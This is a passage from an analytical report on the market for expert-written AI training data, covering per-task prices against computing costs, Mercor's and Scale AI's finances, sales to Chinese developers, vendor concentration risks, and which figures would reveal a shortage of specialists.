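Zhu and Kang's growth figure needs even more caution than their ratio. They estimate that spending on labelling grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while spending on final training runs grew only 1.3-fold. Total spending on labelling can't have grown that fast. Scale AI and Surge together took in about $2.1 billion in 2024, and 88-fold growth to that level would imply only $24 million in 2023, not much more than Lambert's estimate of what Meta alone had spent on preference data. The 88 may be an average of individual vendors' growth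 rates, which would count a tiny company as much as a large one. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it comes largely from Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

### The cost of a single task

Zhu and Kang also compare the cost of data and computing for two models. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of computing and about 600 training items. At $100 an item, the data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. For MiniMax-M1, they put the computing at $500,000 and the data at $14 million, again assuming $100 an item for 140,000 items.

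They point out that data would still cost far more than computing even if the $100 figure were ten times too high. For SkyRL-SQL, the two costs would be equal only at 60 cents an item, which is too little to pay a specialist to write and check a database problem. So the example shows that a small training run can cost much less than having experts write its data.

But both totals are estimates, not known payments. Zhu and Kang chose the $100 themselves, and they note that their MiniMax figure applies only if people labelled the data, which the developer could instead have taken from another model. The $360 also leaves out pre-training and any earlier attempts. A team that trained on the same 600 items 167 times to test different settings would spend as much on computing as on data.

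Leading developers put far more computing into each task. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at developers and at startups that build environments, and several gave a typical price of $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning.

| Case | Data, per task | Computing, per task |
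|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-SQL | $100 (assumed) | $0.60 |
| MiniMax-M1 | $100 (assumed) | $3.57 |
| Leading developers | $200–$2,000 | about $2,400 |

At $2,400 a task, computing costs more than even the expensive tasks, and a faulty task wastes it. The full cost of a task that works is therefore

cost per sound task = (price + computing) / share of tasks that are sound

If a developer spends $2,400 on computing for each task it buys, and half of a cheap vendor's $200 tasks are sound, each sound task costs $5,200 in total. If 90% of an expensive vendor's $2,000 tasks are sound, each sound task costs about $4,900. A developer with a large computing budget can therefore save money by paying ten times as much per task for better work. High prices may reflect the amount of computing that depends on the data as well as the scarcity of experts.

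Competition between developers also raises prices. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. The tasks take experts the same number of hours either way, so the customer pays the difference to keep the tasks from its rivals.

Prices in China are similar. Huxiu reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of how someone used an application, and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) for a complete record of a piece of work.

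### The price of writing the whole internet

Kandpal and Raffel (2025) give a much larger estimate of the value of human work in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated what it would cost to pay people to write each model's training text from scratch. They assumed that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

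At about a fifth of a cent per word, writing a trillion words would cost $2.1 billion. Writing a model's training text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, including hardware, energy and sometimes staff in the cost of training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

The method's assumptions are deliberately low. It puts the cost of writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing.

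Kandpal and Raffel's argument is about fairness. Nearly all of this text comes from the web, and developers paid little or nothing for it, so the estimate measures what they might owe its writers. It can't show whether developers are short of pharmacists to write demonstrations today. The pricing method also doesn't suit fine-tuning data. At about a fifth of a cent per word, a 150-word answer about ibuprofen would cost 32 cents, compared with the $171 estimated earlier for the medicines order. Most of the $171 pays for thinking, checking and rejected drafts, which Kandpal and Raffel chose to leave out.

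### Meta's investment in Scale AI and the growth of its rivals

In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, at a valuation that Huxiu puts at over $29 billion. Many of Scale AI's other customers were Meta's competitors, and a vendor can see from a customer's orders where that customer's model is weak. Reuters reported that month that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with the company.

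Customers could leave because they had alternatives. Surge already had higher revenue than Scale AI in 2024, and its founder told Forbes that the company had been profitable almost from the start. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese profile of Mercor, describes how recruitment companies had also moved into the business. Handshake found experts through its university and careers network, and Turing already had software engineers around the world. Mercor had supplied more than a thousand engineers to Scale AI before it began selling directly to model developers.

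Mercor's finances are the best documented. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarises a financial document obtained by the news site The Information.

| Mercor | Figure |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million |
| Share of revenue from model developers | about 91% |
| Share of revenue paid to contractors | about two-thirds |
| Gross margin, 2025 | about 27% |
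| Gross margin, second quarter of 2026 | 33% |
| Annualised revenue, June 2026 | $2 billion |

The same article reports that revenue grew 70% over a year and that Mercor earned more in these six months than in all of 2025. Both can be true only if revenue fell by at least 30% from the first half of 2025 to the second. The 70% may instead be growth over the preceding six months.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Its direct costs are mainly contractors' pay. If qualified people had become much harder to find, their share of revenue would probably have risen. The rising margin fits better with customers paying for Mercor's ability to recruit, organise and check people quickly. But Mercor also sells some datasets to several customers, which would raise the margin even if experts' pay were rising.

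In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Part of the round went to buying employees' shares. The investors included NVIDIA, which 周 describes as an important Mercor customer. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable.

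Investors are betting mostly on future business. According to 周, Mercor has forecast revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030, with less than a third coming from model developers and 57% from large companies in other industries. Even at a 25% share, developers would be paying Mercor more than nine times what they paid at June's annualised rate. The forecast was made for potential investors, so it is weak evidence of what developers will need.

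Foody also reports a network of more than five million experts. The roughly 30,000 people who work through Mercor each week are about 0.6% of that. Many of the five million are probably unsuited to current projects or no longer interested. Still, Mercor seems to have far more people willing to sign up than it has work for.

### Purchases by Chinese developers

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, two entrepreneurs told Forbes that they had heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is therefore second-hand, and it is not broken down by company or type of data.

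Epoch AI's figures provide a rough check on the $500 million total. An equal share would be $83 million per company. After computing and staff, MiniMax's remaining costs in 2025 came to about $115 million on an annual basis, and Z.ai's to about $96 million. Spending $83 million of that on US data would have left either company very little for everything else. If the total is right, larger companies must account for most of it, or spending has risen a lot since 2025. Huxiu's reporting supports both explanations. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more from outside vendors in 2026, while MiniMax had only recently begun setting up a purchasing process.

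A data vendor told Huxiu that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, seldom buys from outside. But the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Both accounts could be true if a few purchases made a large difference, but no published experiment separates the effect of the purchased environments from that of other changes.

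Mercor's sales to China are small. They made up about 2% of its revenue in the second quarter, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), and Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that Foody put them at under 1% in December. Even 2% of revenue for the whole first half would be only $12 million, so if Forbes's estimate is close, other vendors must make most of the sales. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win more Chinese developers as customers.

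An article in Lawfare calls high-quality data the scarcest ingredient of AI training and argues that US vendors should not be allowed to sell it to Chinese developers. Chinese developers' purchases are reasonable evidence that they value the data, but weaker evidence that it is scarce, since vendors evidently had enough capacity to serve both Chinese and American customers.

### The risks of relying on a few suppliers

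When several competing developers use the same vendor, one security failure can affect all of them. In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor's systems through a supply-chain attack, meaning they compromised something the company relied on, such as another firm's software. Huxiu reports that four terabytes of data leaked and that a class action followed. A vendor's files can include tasks, grading rules and instructions, from which a competitor could work out what a developer is trying to improve.

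Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, says Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach. Yet Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, during the suspension, so other customers must have made up for the loss.

Vendors and model developers depend on each other. 周 argues that vendors such as Mercor have gained power over OpenAI and Anthropic, because exclusive data can decide which model performs best. But Mercor gets nine-tenths of its revenue from model developers, which can cancel projects at short notice or do the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently brought substantially more of the work in-house, which keeps their plans private and avoids the vendor's margin. Of every $100 million a developer spends with Mercor,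 about $67 million goes to contractors, so the developer would save money if it could recruit and manage the same people for less than the remaining $33 million.

Politicians could also cut off part of the supply or the demand. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, has said that vendors with US government contracts shouldn't help develop AI for Chinese companies that are on a Pentagon list. Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery all reportedly have Chinese customers, and some also have US government contracts.

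Developers have become more careful buyers. Besides using the ablations and blacklists described earlier, they now calculate the return on what they spend, Huxiu reports. A published result from Mercor allows a rough version of that calculation. Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to further train an open Qwen model, and the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million, or about $35,000 to $345,000 per percentage point gained. Mercor ran this test itself, so a developer would want to see whether the gain carried over to work that Mercor hadn't designed.

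Vendors also can't sell a developer the same material twice. Once a model has learned from tasks in one branch of law, the next order has to cover another, so sales can keep growing even if there are plenty of lawyers.

### Figures that could reveal a shortage

Revenue alone can't show whether people are scarce. Take the medicines order again, and assume that the vendor passes two-thirds of its revenue to labellers and reviewers, as Mercor does. Vendor revenue is then

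revenue = items × hours per item × hourly pay / (2/3)

Revenue could rise by 70% for at least three different reasons.

| What changed | Items | Hours per item | Hourly pay | Vendor's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 10,000 | 2.86 | $60 | $2.57 million |
| The developer ordered more | 17,000 | 2.86 | $60 | $4.37 million |
| Pharmacists became scarce | 10,000 | 2.86 | $102 | $4.37 million |
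| The model became harder to defeat | 10,000 | 4.86 | $60 | $4.37 million |

Only the rise in hourly pay would indicate a shortage of pharmacists. The extra hours would suggest a shortage of questions the model still gets wrong, as with the linguist whose output collapsed. If the vendor delivered 17,000 items at the old rate, supply kept up with demand.

The most useful figure would therefore be pay for the same task, done by people with the same qualifications, over several years. Average pay can rise just because vendors hire more doctors and fewer general writers. The best-known like-for-like comparison is the pay cut on Mercor's Instagram project, which points to a surplus of people for general work. No comparable series exists for specialists. Researchers could track specialist listings from month to month, such as Mercor's advertisement for lawyers who had practised in China for at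 least two years, at $70 to $80 an hour.

Orders that vendors turned down or delivered late would be just as informative, especially if vendors recorded why. They would be better evidence than Mercor's estimate that leading developers have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, which is a seller's guess at future demand. If a vendor raised its pay and still couldn't find enough pharmacists, for example, it would be short of people. If it found enough but rejected most of their drafts, it would be short of good work or of people able to manage and check it.

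The interviews by Barber and Denain come closest to this kind of evidence. One founder said the only thing holding back the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the quality customers required. Another said that finding experts "isn't that hard" compared with managing them and checking their work. Mercor's Chirag Mahapatra, however, told Huxiu that although the supply of experts had grown surprisingly fast, building the network had become difficult because a good Python programmer was no longer enough. Mercor now has to find someone who has, for example, connected different programs inside a company's customer records system.
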